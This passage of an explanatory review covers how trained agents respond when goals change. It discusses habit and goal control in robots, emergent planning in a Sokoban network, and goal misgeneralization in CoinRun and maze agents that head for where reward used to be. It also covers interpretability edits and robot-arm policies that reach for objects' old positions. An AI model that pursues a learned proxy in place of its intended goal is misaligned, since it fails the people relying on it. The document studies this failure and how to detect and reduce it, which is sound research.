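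The robot first moved at random for 100,000 steps to collect experience. It then trained with a reward of 1,000 at the left exit and 500 at the right. Practice reduced uncertainty faster in the habitual intention than in the goal-directed one, so the habitual intention gained influence and the search needed fewer rounds.

Han and colleagues trained simulated robots for 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps, then reduced the left exit's reward to zero and replaced the goal image with one from the right exit. For each length of training, they repeated the experiment with 50 random network initialisations and recorded the first two attempts after the change, for a total of 100 attempts. Robots with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training switched significantly towards the right exit, while those with 160,000 or 320,000 steps changed less. Habit had more influence over the longer-trained robots.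 Some robots set off towards the left exit and then turned round.

Unlike a frozen policy, the network kept learning during the test, but this probably had little effect on the first two attempts. The program updated the network once every five steps, and two attempts could last at most 120 steps, so there were at most 24 updates. Most of the immediate change must have come from the new goal image.

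Han and colleagues built the division between habit and goal into the network by giving the goal image to one part and withholding it from the other, so the habitual part could not have responded to the switch directly. The experiment shows that, given such a division and a rule that favours the more certain part, long practice can produce the overtraining effect in an agent that works from camera images. It does not show that a robot policy develops separate habitual and goal-directed parts on its own as it learns.

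The goal switch also gave the robot more help than devaluation gives a rat. A rat learns that one food has become unpleasant and has to work out what to do about it. The program updated the robot's record of the left exit's reward and then supplied a picture of the other exit, so in this respect the procedure resembled a new instruction.

Han and colleagues then measured how long the robots took to relearn, up to 80 per cent of the best possible performance, after 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps of initial training. Robots that had trained longer relearned more slowly. The less expected reason was that, during relearning, they became less certain of their habits and relied more on the goal-directed intention, which was itself slow to adjust. An observer who saw only the persistent trips to the left might have attributed them entirely to habit.

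In another experiment, Han and colleagues did freeze the network after training. They trained 12 robots with equal rewards at both exits, so the robots learned to use either one. They then gave the frozen robots new goals, such as reaching a spot in the middle of the maze or seeing as much red as possible, and used only the goal-directed intention to choose movements. The robots usually succeeded, which shows that a frozen network can respond to a new goal if it receives the goal as an input and the program can search for a way to achieve it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot may fail to reach places it never visited through habit.

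### A model-free player that learned to plan

Han and colleagues knew which part of their robot was habitual because they had built it. In an agent without such labels, behaviour may not show whether an action is habitual or goal-directed, because the same action can come from goal-directed control, habit or both (*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents*, 2026). Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network that had learned to play Sokoban.

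Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush and colleagues used a version with an eight-by-eight grid and four boxes. Their agent learned by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. It was model-free in the sense that its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the effects of its moves and no procedure for searching through possible moves. It did have a three-layer memory laid out like the board, and it processed each position three times before moving.

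Bush and colleagues first tested whether the network's activity contained information about its future moves. They used linear probes, which are classifiers that make predictions from a weighted sum of the activity at one square. One set of probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the other predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each single-square probe had only 160 weights, so it was unlikely to be computing the answer by itself. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000, where the probes did far better than ones given only the board.

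Across the whole board, the predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers could watch these routes develop before the player moved. The network extended some routes forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets, often several at once. In some positions, it began with an obvious route that would not work and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player wait for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of processing, the probes predicted the player's later behaviour more accurately, as would be expected if the network was using the time to improve a plan.

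A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's plans. They designed puzzles that could be solved by a short route or a long one. The player normally took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the player solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added patterns from random probes, scaled to a similar size.

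| Layer altered | Player's own route: trained probes | Player's own route: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five sets of probes tested on 200 puzzles, which are rotations and reflections of 25 originals. Results from the random probes varied widely, but the difference in the third layer was large for both kinds of route. Altering the activity also changed the plan for the rest of the board, so the intervention did more than block a single move. During training, the player began to benefit from extra waiting time around when the probes could decode its plans well.

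The interventions are strong evidence that these internal predictions guide the player's moves. The evidence that the player evaluates routes and rejects bad ones is weaker because it comes mainly from examples. Sokoban also suits this network unusually well, since the network's memory has one location for each square of the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a version of Pac-Man, but they left open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

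Even so, the result shows that we can't infer the kind of control from the training method alone. "Model-free" describes what the designers supplied and how the agent learned, but the network may develop predictions of its own. Likewise, a policy trained by imitation may have stored little more than which movement followed which image, or it may have learned to predict where objects will end up and to use those predictions.

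Planning does not guarantee sensitivity to devaluation, either. Bush and colleagues changed the route their player took to a solution, but not the value of solving the puzzle. The board shows where the targets are, but not what filling them is worth. If the designers froze the player's weights and then stopped rewarding boxes on targets, it would still plan routes for the boxes and push them onto the targets.

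## Game agents that go where the reward used to be

Experimenters move a rat's starting point in the plus-shaped maze to find out what controls its choice, and they can test a game-playing agent in a similar way by moving the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents in games where the reward always appeared in the same part of the level, then put it somewhere else. The agents still got past obstacles and through mazes skilfully, but they usually went to where the reward used to be.

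Each agent learned from images of the game through reinforcement learning, typically over 200 million steps. A program generated 100,000 different training levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a series of moves. The agents did not learn during the tests.

### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the attempt. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it and continued to the end of the level.

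The remaining explanations were that the agent was heading for the end wall or that it was simply moving right. Both would look the same in an ordinary level, because the wall stops the agent either way. The researchers therefore changed the wall so the agent could pass through it.

| What controls the agent | Coin moved to the middle | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
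| The end wall | Runs to the wall | Stops at the wall or returns to it |
| A tendency to move right | Runs to the wall | Goes through the wall |
| What the agent did | Usually ran to the wall | Went through it in all 114 trials |

The result fits "move right" better than "go to the wall". Moving right is not quite response control, since the agent has to time its jumps differently in each level, but it is not place control either. The plus-shaped maze would not distinguish moving in a fixed direction from going to a place, because a rat that always heads west ends up in the west arm from either starting point.

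An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it, so its score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten agents that differed only in their random starting conditions, and tested each on 1,000 levels. Making the coin invisible hardly changed how much reward the agents collected. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with a simple script that moved right and jumped at random. Across 50,000 levels, the agent got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time and the script 55.50 per cent. The script was not designed to avoid monsters, so better survival could explain the agent's small advantage. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

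Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that could not see it, so the coin may have influenced its behavior slightly.

### What the critic valued

These agents had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to adjust the actor, but after training the actor chose moves without the critic.

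Langosco and colleagues collected the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere. Having a coin in view made no significant difference at any stage.

In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic's value estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the agent had been acting on the critic's values, it should have stayed there or come back, but the actor moved it through the wall and further right while the critic's estimate fell. The actor had come to depend on direction and the critic on location, even though they shared most of their network and had learned from the same experience.

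The critic resembles the model-free learner at the maze junction, whose stored value for going left stayed the same when the apple went rotten. The critic assigned a high value to the view of the end wall, and that value did not fall when the coin was missing. The actor is closer to Hull's stimulus-response link, since it stores a probability for each move but no estimate of its value. An experimenter who looked only at the critic's values would have predicted the wrong behaviour at the wall. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could pursue the wrong thing even if the critic had learned the correct values.

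### Cheese in the upper right corner

In the second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

As a maze probe, this experiment rules out more than the rat version does. Each maze has a different layout, so no fixed series of turns leads to the corner, and the agent can't be a response learner. It also isn't following the cheese, which leaves place control. However, the mouse always starts in the lower left, so a general tendency to move up and to the right would look much the same as heading for the corner, and the researchers ran no equivalent of the permeable wall.

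The agent also had information that rats lack in an ordinary probe trial. A rat that returns to the food's old place may still expect food there, but the maze agent received a picture of the whole maze at every step, showing the cheese in its new position and nothing in the corner. Missing information therefore can't explain its visit to the corner, although the network may never have learned to use the picture.

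Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region in the upper right corner, ranging in size from 1 by 1 to 16 by 16 squares. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze. The researchers were surprised that agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer reliably in the corner.

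### Inside a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internals of one of these agents. During training, the cheese had appeared anywhere in the upper right 5 by 5 squares. They ran the agent in thousands of new mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside that region and the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner.

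The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so "corner-seeker" would be the wrong description in most of them, but it did not seek cheese reliably either. Two agents trained with smaller regions, 1 by 1 and 2 by 2 squares, never pursued cheese outside the upper right.

The agent's choice depended on the maze. Mini and colleagues predicted it from three distances: from the cheese to the corner in a straight line, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The shorter each distance was, the more likely the agent was to go for the cheese. These predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". Straight-line distance seemed to matter even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps, although only the number of steps affects how soon the agent gets its reward. Cheese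 just behind a wall may have attracted the agent because it looked close.

The researchers then looked for the part of the network that recorded where the cheese was. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, activity was high where the cheese was.

To check whether the network used this information, Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 per cent. The channels therefore influenced the agent mainly through the location of the cheese, though the 11 per cent suggests they carried some other information too.

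In a more direct test, the researchers raised one of the 32,768 values at this stage of the network to 5.5, as though there were cheese at the matching spot. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the path to the chosen square, so that long paths did not score worse just for their length. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with the cheese removed, the mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of registering cheese.

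Throughout the experiments, the agent still tended to head for the upper-right corner, where the reward used to be. It was harder to send the agent to squares farther from the path to that corner. When the researchers copied in activity from mazes with cheese in the lower right, the agent usually still went to the upper right.

### How two influences can share one policy

The last layer of a policy's network gives each possible move a score, and a higher score makes the move more probable. Anything in the network that raises a score therefore affects whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner, so the policy doesn't need a separate mechanism to choose between them.

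Suppose that, at a fork, the sight of cheese adds c to the score for one direction and the corner's pull adds k to the score for the other. If the other moves are negligible, the probability of turning towards the cheese is

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(k − c)).

The table gives some imaginary values.

| Situation | c | k | Probability of turning towards the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese close to the fork | 2 | 1 | 73% |
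| Cheese far from the fork | 0.5 | 1 | 38% |
| Signal for cheese removed | 0 | 1 | 27% |

The corner attracts the agent equally strongly in every row, but an observer would mostly see object control if the cheese were always nearby and place control if it were always distant.

Mini and colleagues found evidence that the two influences are at least partly separate. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with cheese, subtracted its activity in the same maze without cheese, and called the difference a cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the agent was running made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. They built a second vector by comparing a maze that had a path to the top-right corner with the original maze. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner. Subtracting the first vector and adding the second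 produced both effects.

This resembles the behavior of the rats that went back to where the food had been when lidocaine silenced the brain region supporting their habitual turn. In both cases, once the experimenter weakened the influence controlling behavior, another that was already present could take over.

However, a simple sum of two pulls can't fully explain the agent's behavior. Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner.

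Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several context-dependent goals, but the evidence doesn't show that it has goals in the sense used in animal psychology. The 11 channels record where the cheese is, and editing them changes where the agent goes. None of the edits changed what cheese was worth, so they can't show whether its worth influenced the agent. A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), maps a Sokoban-playing network in similar detail and describes channels that become active at squares from which the player would move up, down, left or right. One aim of that research is to identify a model's goal directly, so that developers can watch for goal misgeneralization.

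### A yellow gem or a red line

An agent that reliably goes to an object may have learned to identify it by an unexpected feature. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it couldn't rely on location. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In mazes where it could reach the gem without crossing the line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102). It seemed to have learned to look for yellow rather than for a line.

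Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this comparison. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The agent may have preferred the gem partly because it couldn't always see the line. A test of the cup robot would have the same problem if the camera were too coarse to show the crack.

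Researchers redrew the objects so that both stayed visible, simplified the mazes, and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most agents trained to reach a yellow line still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and which levels the agent trains on.

The explanation is that computers store yellow as full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel. An agent that happened to rely on green would be as drawn to a green line as to a yellow one. Against a black background, agents choosing between a red line and a green line split about evenly. Agents' preferences in that test explained about 56 per cent of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line, so the colour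 channel was important but not the only factor.

A preference for colour isn't universal, either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to fetch objects of various shapes and colours, then offered them 276 different pairs. Shape generally influenced their choices more than colour did. The choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

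Most of these agents had trained in two stages, with a different object in each. After the second stage, they still favoured features of the first object, even those the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to favour it more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features. For example, an agent that learned to fetch a red cross and then a red ring might strongly favour red objects but only weakly favour rings. An old target can therefore still influence an agent's behaviour after it is retrained on a new one.

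### Varying where the reward appears

The obvious remedy is to move the reward during training. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to go to the coin in the test, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20 per cent of the level. Their agents then collected coins anywhere in the level, including places where none had appeared in training.

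This behaviour has proved harder to prevent in mazes. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a simplified version of the cheese game in which the cheese was usually in the upper-left corner. Agents kept going to that corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of training levels. In a related game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in 1 per cent of levels was enough, so the percentage needed depends on the task.

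Standard training maximises average reward, so rare exceptions have little effect. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of levels, and an agent that always goes to the corner earns 1 point in those levels and nothing in the others. Its average is 0.99, which is 0.01 below the best possible. Training that ends once an agent is within 0.01 of the best score may well stop with this agent.

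Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods based on regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could get there. The corner-seeking agent has a regret of 0 in most levels and 1 in the exceptions, where the cheese is not in the corner. A program that keeps choosing levels with high regret will keep presenting these exceptions, until an agent that ignores the cheese loses substantial reward. In the cheese game, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went to the cheese even when it was away from the corner in only 1 per cent of the original levels. The most capable method, given an exact calculation of regret, worked in all three of their games even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels were exceptions.

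That exact calculation requires a program that can solve every level, which is seldom available outside simple games. With estimated regret, the same method did worse than ordinary training in one of the three games. The regret-based methods failed if no training level placed the cheese away from the corner, unless the training program could create such levels. They also assume that the designers can supply the correct reward in the unusual cases.

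The length of training matters as well as its variety. In Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, the cheese was in the upper left corner in about a third of attempts and anywhere in the maze in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed for the upper left region, picking up the cheese if it could do so on the way. In the third and last stage, it went straight to the cheese. Stopping training at the second stage would have produced an agent that sought a place rather than the cheese, despite the varied data. Elliott and colleagues expected this order because their theory predicts that simple policies with lower rewards come before complex policies with higher ones. The agent became more flexible with practice, whereas most rats in the dual-solution task became more rigid.

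Armstrong and colleagues tried a remedy that doesn't need varied rewards in training. Their ACE agent first looked at 50 levels with the coin in new places, without receiving any reward. It then produced two hypotheses about what had earned reward in training, one matching the coin and the other the right-hand end of the level. A person could choose between the hypotheses by picking one of two pictures. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. A version that pursued both hypotheses without a human choice got it in 65.42 per cent, and the standard agent in 59.13 per cent. ACE belongs to Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, so the result is hard for others to examine. The improvement also required more training in the new levels, so it does not show that the original policy could have found the coin.

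### The missing devaluation test

These experiments changed where the reward was, what it looked like or how often it moved, but none made the old location or the reward itself worthless and then checked whether the agent stopped going there. Moving the cheese can't show whether the trip to the corner is a location-bound habit triggered by the sight of a maze or depends on a stored value of being in the corner. If it depends on that value, the agent should stop going there when the value falls.

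A devaluation test of this frozen policy would have needed an input showing the current value of the cheese or the corner, but the agent received only a picture of the maze.

One of the games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* comes close to such a test. In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worthless, and both counts were visible on screen. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the edge of the screen.

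The agent had never had a chance to learn that a spare key was useless. Although its behavior looks like a failed devaluation test for keys, it may have lacked the knowledge it needed to adjust, like the rats that had not yet tasted the sugar again after their illness.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent whose inputs included the reward it had just received. In a simulated three-dimensional world, it had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. After training, the researchers gave it a partner that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent kept following and losing points, and did far worse than if it had moved at random. The experiment is closer to a reversed contingency than to devaluation, because the points kept their value but following the partner now lost them. A frozen policy could have detected this change from its reward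 input, unlike a change made only in the training program.

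## Robot arms that reach for an object's old position

Moving the object a robot arm has to pick up corresponds to moving the cheese in a maze. Most experiments of this kind use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a single arm and one of the most popular tests of vision-language-action models. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) counted 79 papers from March 2026 alone that report LIBERO results.

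### What a LIBERO score measures

People recorded LIBERO's demonstrations by steering the simulated arm. One camera faces the table and another sits on the arm's wrist. A typical instruction is "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". Researchers usually test on 40 tasks in four suites of ten, which *DIVA* (2026) describes.

| Suite | What stays the same across tasks | What differs |
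|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The objects and the pick-and-place goal | The position that identifies the target, such as which of two identical bowls to take |
| Object | The pick-and-place structure | The object to pick up |
| Goal | The objects and their arrangement | What to do with them |
| Long | Little | Objects, layouts and actions, in tasks with several stages |

Although the tasks differ, each is tested in scenes almost identical to its training scenes. Zhou and colleagues point out that the instruction, objects, background and definition of success are the same, and that the objects shift too little for a person to notice. As with the cup robot when nothing moves, a policy that reaches for where the salad dressing was in training could score as well as one that locates it in the test scene.

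A policy can also score well without understanding the instruction. Jiang and colleagues trained a small network of about 90 million parameters that couldn't read text and instead used the task's number to look up a learned code. It succeeded in 99.0 per cent of Spatial episodes, 100 per cent of Object, 98.8 per cent of Goal and 92.4 per cent of Long. On the first three suites, it came within one percentage point of the best published result. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that other high-scoring policies may still understand their instructions, since a policy that did would also score well.

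### Objects moved, replaced and removed

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO by changing the LIBERO scenes and instructions. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, three downloadable VLAs. In one task, they replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, and the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm still reached for its usual position and closed its gripper on nothing. When they changed the instruction to a string of random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before and grasped the salad dressing.

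These examples show that the arm's movement depended little on the object or the instruction, but no demonstration had shown the arm what to do when the object was missing or the instruction made no sense. Moving the object is a fairer test because a correct action still exists. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position (in the test's distance units), while π0.5 had some success up to about 0.4 units. When Zhou and colleagues changed positions in the Goal suite, π0.5 had a success rate of 0.38 and the other two scored 0.

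In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether clutter could explain such failures. They added distracting objects to some scenes and moved the target in others. Five of their ten models, including π0, lost only a little accuracy with extra objects but much more when the target was moved.

Fei and colleagues then kept the scene the same and changed the goal, for example by asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where the arm had always fetched the alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the arms tended to carry out the original task. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction as with the real one. They concluded that the models tended to ignore language.

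### Following the scene or following the instruction

An arm that returns to an object's old position could be responding to the familiar scene or to the name in the instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in six vision-language-action models (VLAs). They recorded where the gripper first closed, because you can't tell from a low success rate where the arm went. When objects were moved in the Spatial suite, for example, SmolVLA's gripper first closed on the requested object in 88.8 per cent of episodes, but the model never completed the task.

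The first test swapped the requested object with another but kept the instruction the same. The second kept the scene the same but requested a different object in it. Suppose the arm has learned to fetch soup from place A in one set of scenes and butter from place B in another, and the butter in the soup scene is at place C. When the instruction asks for butter in the soup scene, where the arm goes shows what controls it.

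| What controls the arm | Soup moved, soup requested | Soup scene, butter requested |
|---|---|---|
| The familiar scene | A, the soup's old place | A, where this scene's task was |
| The place remembered for the requested object | A, the soup's old place | B, the butter's training location |
| The requested object | The soup | C, where the butter is |

Unlike the first test, the second can distinguish the top two rows. The next table gives the number of episodes in which each model first closed its gripper at each place. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA had 100 episodes per test, and the others had 200.

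| Model | Swap: old place | Swap: requested object | New request: scene's usual place | New request: object's training location | New request: requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

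Zhang and colleagues call the behaviour of the first three models a scene shortcut and that of the last three an instruction shortcut. Fei and colleagues' conclusion therefore fits OpenVLA-OFT well, but not π0. Changing the instruction does change where π0 moves the arm, but the arm goes to a remembered place. An experimenter who saw the arm change direction after a new request, but did not check what it grasped, could mistake this for object control.

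Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found the same kind of retrieval in π0.5 and in GR00T-N1.7, a newer model from Nvidia. They changed scenes and instructions in 381 ways and compared π0.5's behaviour with what it had learned in training. In 69 per cent of attempts, π0.5 repeated the original behaviour, carried out another task from training or mixed the two. It did roughly what the new situation required in 27 per cent, and its movement lost all coherence in only 4 per cent. GR00T-N1.7 followed familiar behaviour in 73 per cent of attempts and met the new requirement in 14 per cent.

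However, when Chen and colleagues shifted the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it, so π0.5 was not simply replaying a movement to fixed coordinates. They also swapped two objects and then shifted the one now in the target's old position. In all nine of these trials, the arm tracked the shifted object, even though the instruction named the other one. Memory seems to bring the arm to roughly the right area, and vision then guides it to whatever is there. A small displacement can therefore make a policy that relies on place control over long distances look as if it has object control.

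None of these tests varied the arm's starting pose separately, so they can't fully distinguish a policy that reaches for a remembered place from one that repeats a remembered movement and uses vision to adjust it at the end.

### Attention that follows the moved object

Unlike the other models, π0.5 sometimes reached the object after a swap. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for signs that the model could locate the object even when the arm went elsewhere.

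A VLA divides its input into tokens, which are small patches of the camera images and pieces of the instruction. Attention lets one token take in information from others, and each pair of tokens has a weight that determines how much passes between them. Zhang and colleagues measured the weights from the tokens of an object's name to the image patches that contained the object.

When a wine bottle was moved, the share of the measured attention on its new position rose from 0 to 30 per cent in π0.5. Averaged over nine moved objects, attention to the object was 6.38 times the image average when the instruction named it and 1.30 times when the instruction named something else, so attention depended on the name and not just on how conspicuous the object was. In the four other models tested, attention to the named object ranged from 0.79 to 1.50 times the image average.

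The three π models all started from PaliGemma, a vision-language model whose attention also follows a moved object. After training on robot data but before training on LIBERO, π0.5 still had this ability, while π0 and π0-FAST had lost it. Two policies can therefore make the same mistake because one can't locate the object and the other locates it but goes elsewhere.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), which Zhang and colleagues discuss, reports a related gap, in which a target's identity can be read from a policy's internal activity even when the arm reaches for something else. The paper tests π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two policies that incorporate world models by changing the instructions while keeping the scene the same. Identifying a target internally does not mean that the policy has located it in the image, and evidence that it has done either does not show whether the information affects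 the movement.

### Cutting one pathway at a time

Zhang and colleagues blocked connections inside π0.5 while it controlled the arm, much as Packard and McGaugh had silenced one brain region at a time in rats. The instruction can influence the arm through two pathways. In the grounding pathway, information from the instruction goes to the image tokens and then to the action tokens, which produce the movement. In the direct pathway, it goes straight to the action tokens.

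The researchers blocked each pathway by setting the relevant attention weights to zero throughout the network, without changing the camera images or the instruction. They used 200 episodes in which the requested object had swapped places with another.

| Pathway blocked in π0.5 | First closed on the moved object | First closed at the old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
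| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column uses a stricter count than the 42 reaches reported earlier, because it leaves out reaches in two of the five tasks. In those two tasks, the moved object stood where the arm had learned to fetch other objects, so the arm could find it by luck when reaching for a remembered place. Leaving out those reaches is also why completed tasks could outnumber counted reaches when the direct pathway was blocked.

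Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated reaches to the moved object, so the policy must have been using that pathway's information about where the object was. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled those reaches and nearly halved the returns to the training location, so the direct pathway had been pulling the arm back there.

This conflict did not show in familiar scenes, because both pathways lead the arm to the object when it is where it was in training. Either pathway alone was usually enough. With the direct pathway blocked, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. In a repeat of the experiment with 250 episodes, it reached the object 249 times without the direct pathway and 213 times without the grounding pathway.

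Zhang and colleagues also showed that the direct pathway could carry a specific remembered location. In a task where the orange juice had been moved, they gave the image tokens the correct instruction and the action tokens the instruction for a second object. The gripper first closed at that second object's training location in 16 of 50 episodes. It never did so when the action tokens received the correct instruction or none at all.

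Weakening one influence on π0.5's behavior revealed another, as in Packard and McGaugh's rats. But π0.5 recovered only partially, and π0 did not recover. π0 still went to the object's old position in 198 of 200 episodes when its direct pathway was blocked, which fits the earlier evidence that it could no longer locate a named object.

The two pathways do not cleanly separate object control from memory. Instruction tokens already contain some image information when the action tokens attend to them, and image tokens may also carry associations with a training location. Even with both pathways blocked, π0.5 went to the old position in 86 of 200 episodes, so the scene itself must have influenced where it went.

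### Steering a frozen policy towards the object

If one pathway helps and the other hinders, a program could strengthen the first and weaken the second. Zhang and colleagues did this without changing the policy's weights.

To produce a chunk of movements, π0.5 starts with random numbers and adjusts them in small steps. At each step, the network predicts a velocity v, which specifies how to change the numbers. Zhang and colleagues had the network make this prediction three times: normally, with the main camera's image tokens unable to read the names of objects, and with the action tokens unable to read the instruction. Subtraction then gives the effect of each pathway:

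v_g = v − v(names hidden from the image tokens)

v_d = v − v(instruction hidden from the action tokens)

The method, called Pathway-Separated Guidance, replaces v with

ṽ = v + a × v_g − b × v_d.

The researchers set a to 5 and b to 1, which removes the direct effect and adds five times the grounding effect. In an imaginary one-dimensional example, positive velocities move the arm towards the object and negative velocities move it towards the object's old position. The normal prediction is −1. It becomes −1.4 without the object names and −0.2 without the direct pathway, so v_g is 0.4 and v_d is −0.8. The guided velocity is −1 + 5 × 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.8, so the arm now moves towards the object.

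| Test of π0.5 | Reached the target, before and after | Completed the task, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Object suite, positions changed | 22.0% → 52.6% | 16.6% → 40.8% |
| Object, Goal and Spatial suites, positions changed | 62.6% → 76.5% | 31.7% → 44.7% |
| The same three suites, new requests | 44.6% → 50.4% | 29.6% → 34.3% |
| Original LIBERO tasks | Not measured | 96.7% → 95.2% |

Since the weights stayed the same, π0.5 must already have been able to grasp many of the objects it normally failed to reach. For the milk carton, reaches rose from 0 to 46 out of 50. Some of the episodes that Zhang and colleagues used to choose a and b were also in the main test. The reach rate still rose from 18.2 to 42.5 per cent on Object episodes that shared no task or starting state with those used to choose a and b.

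Strengthening the whole instruction was less effective. An earlier method, CAG, amplifies the difference between the policy's predictions with and without the instruction, which strengthens both pathways at once. When the alphabet soup moved, CAG reduced reaches to the soup from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the gripper most often first closed on the butter that had taken the soup's place. A policy that seems to ignore its instruction may need the instruction's influence weakened along one pathway and strengthened along the other.

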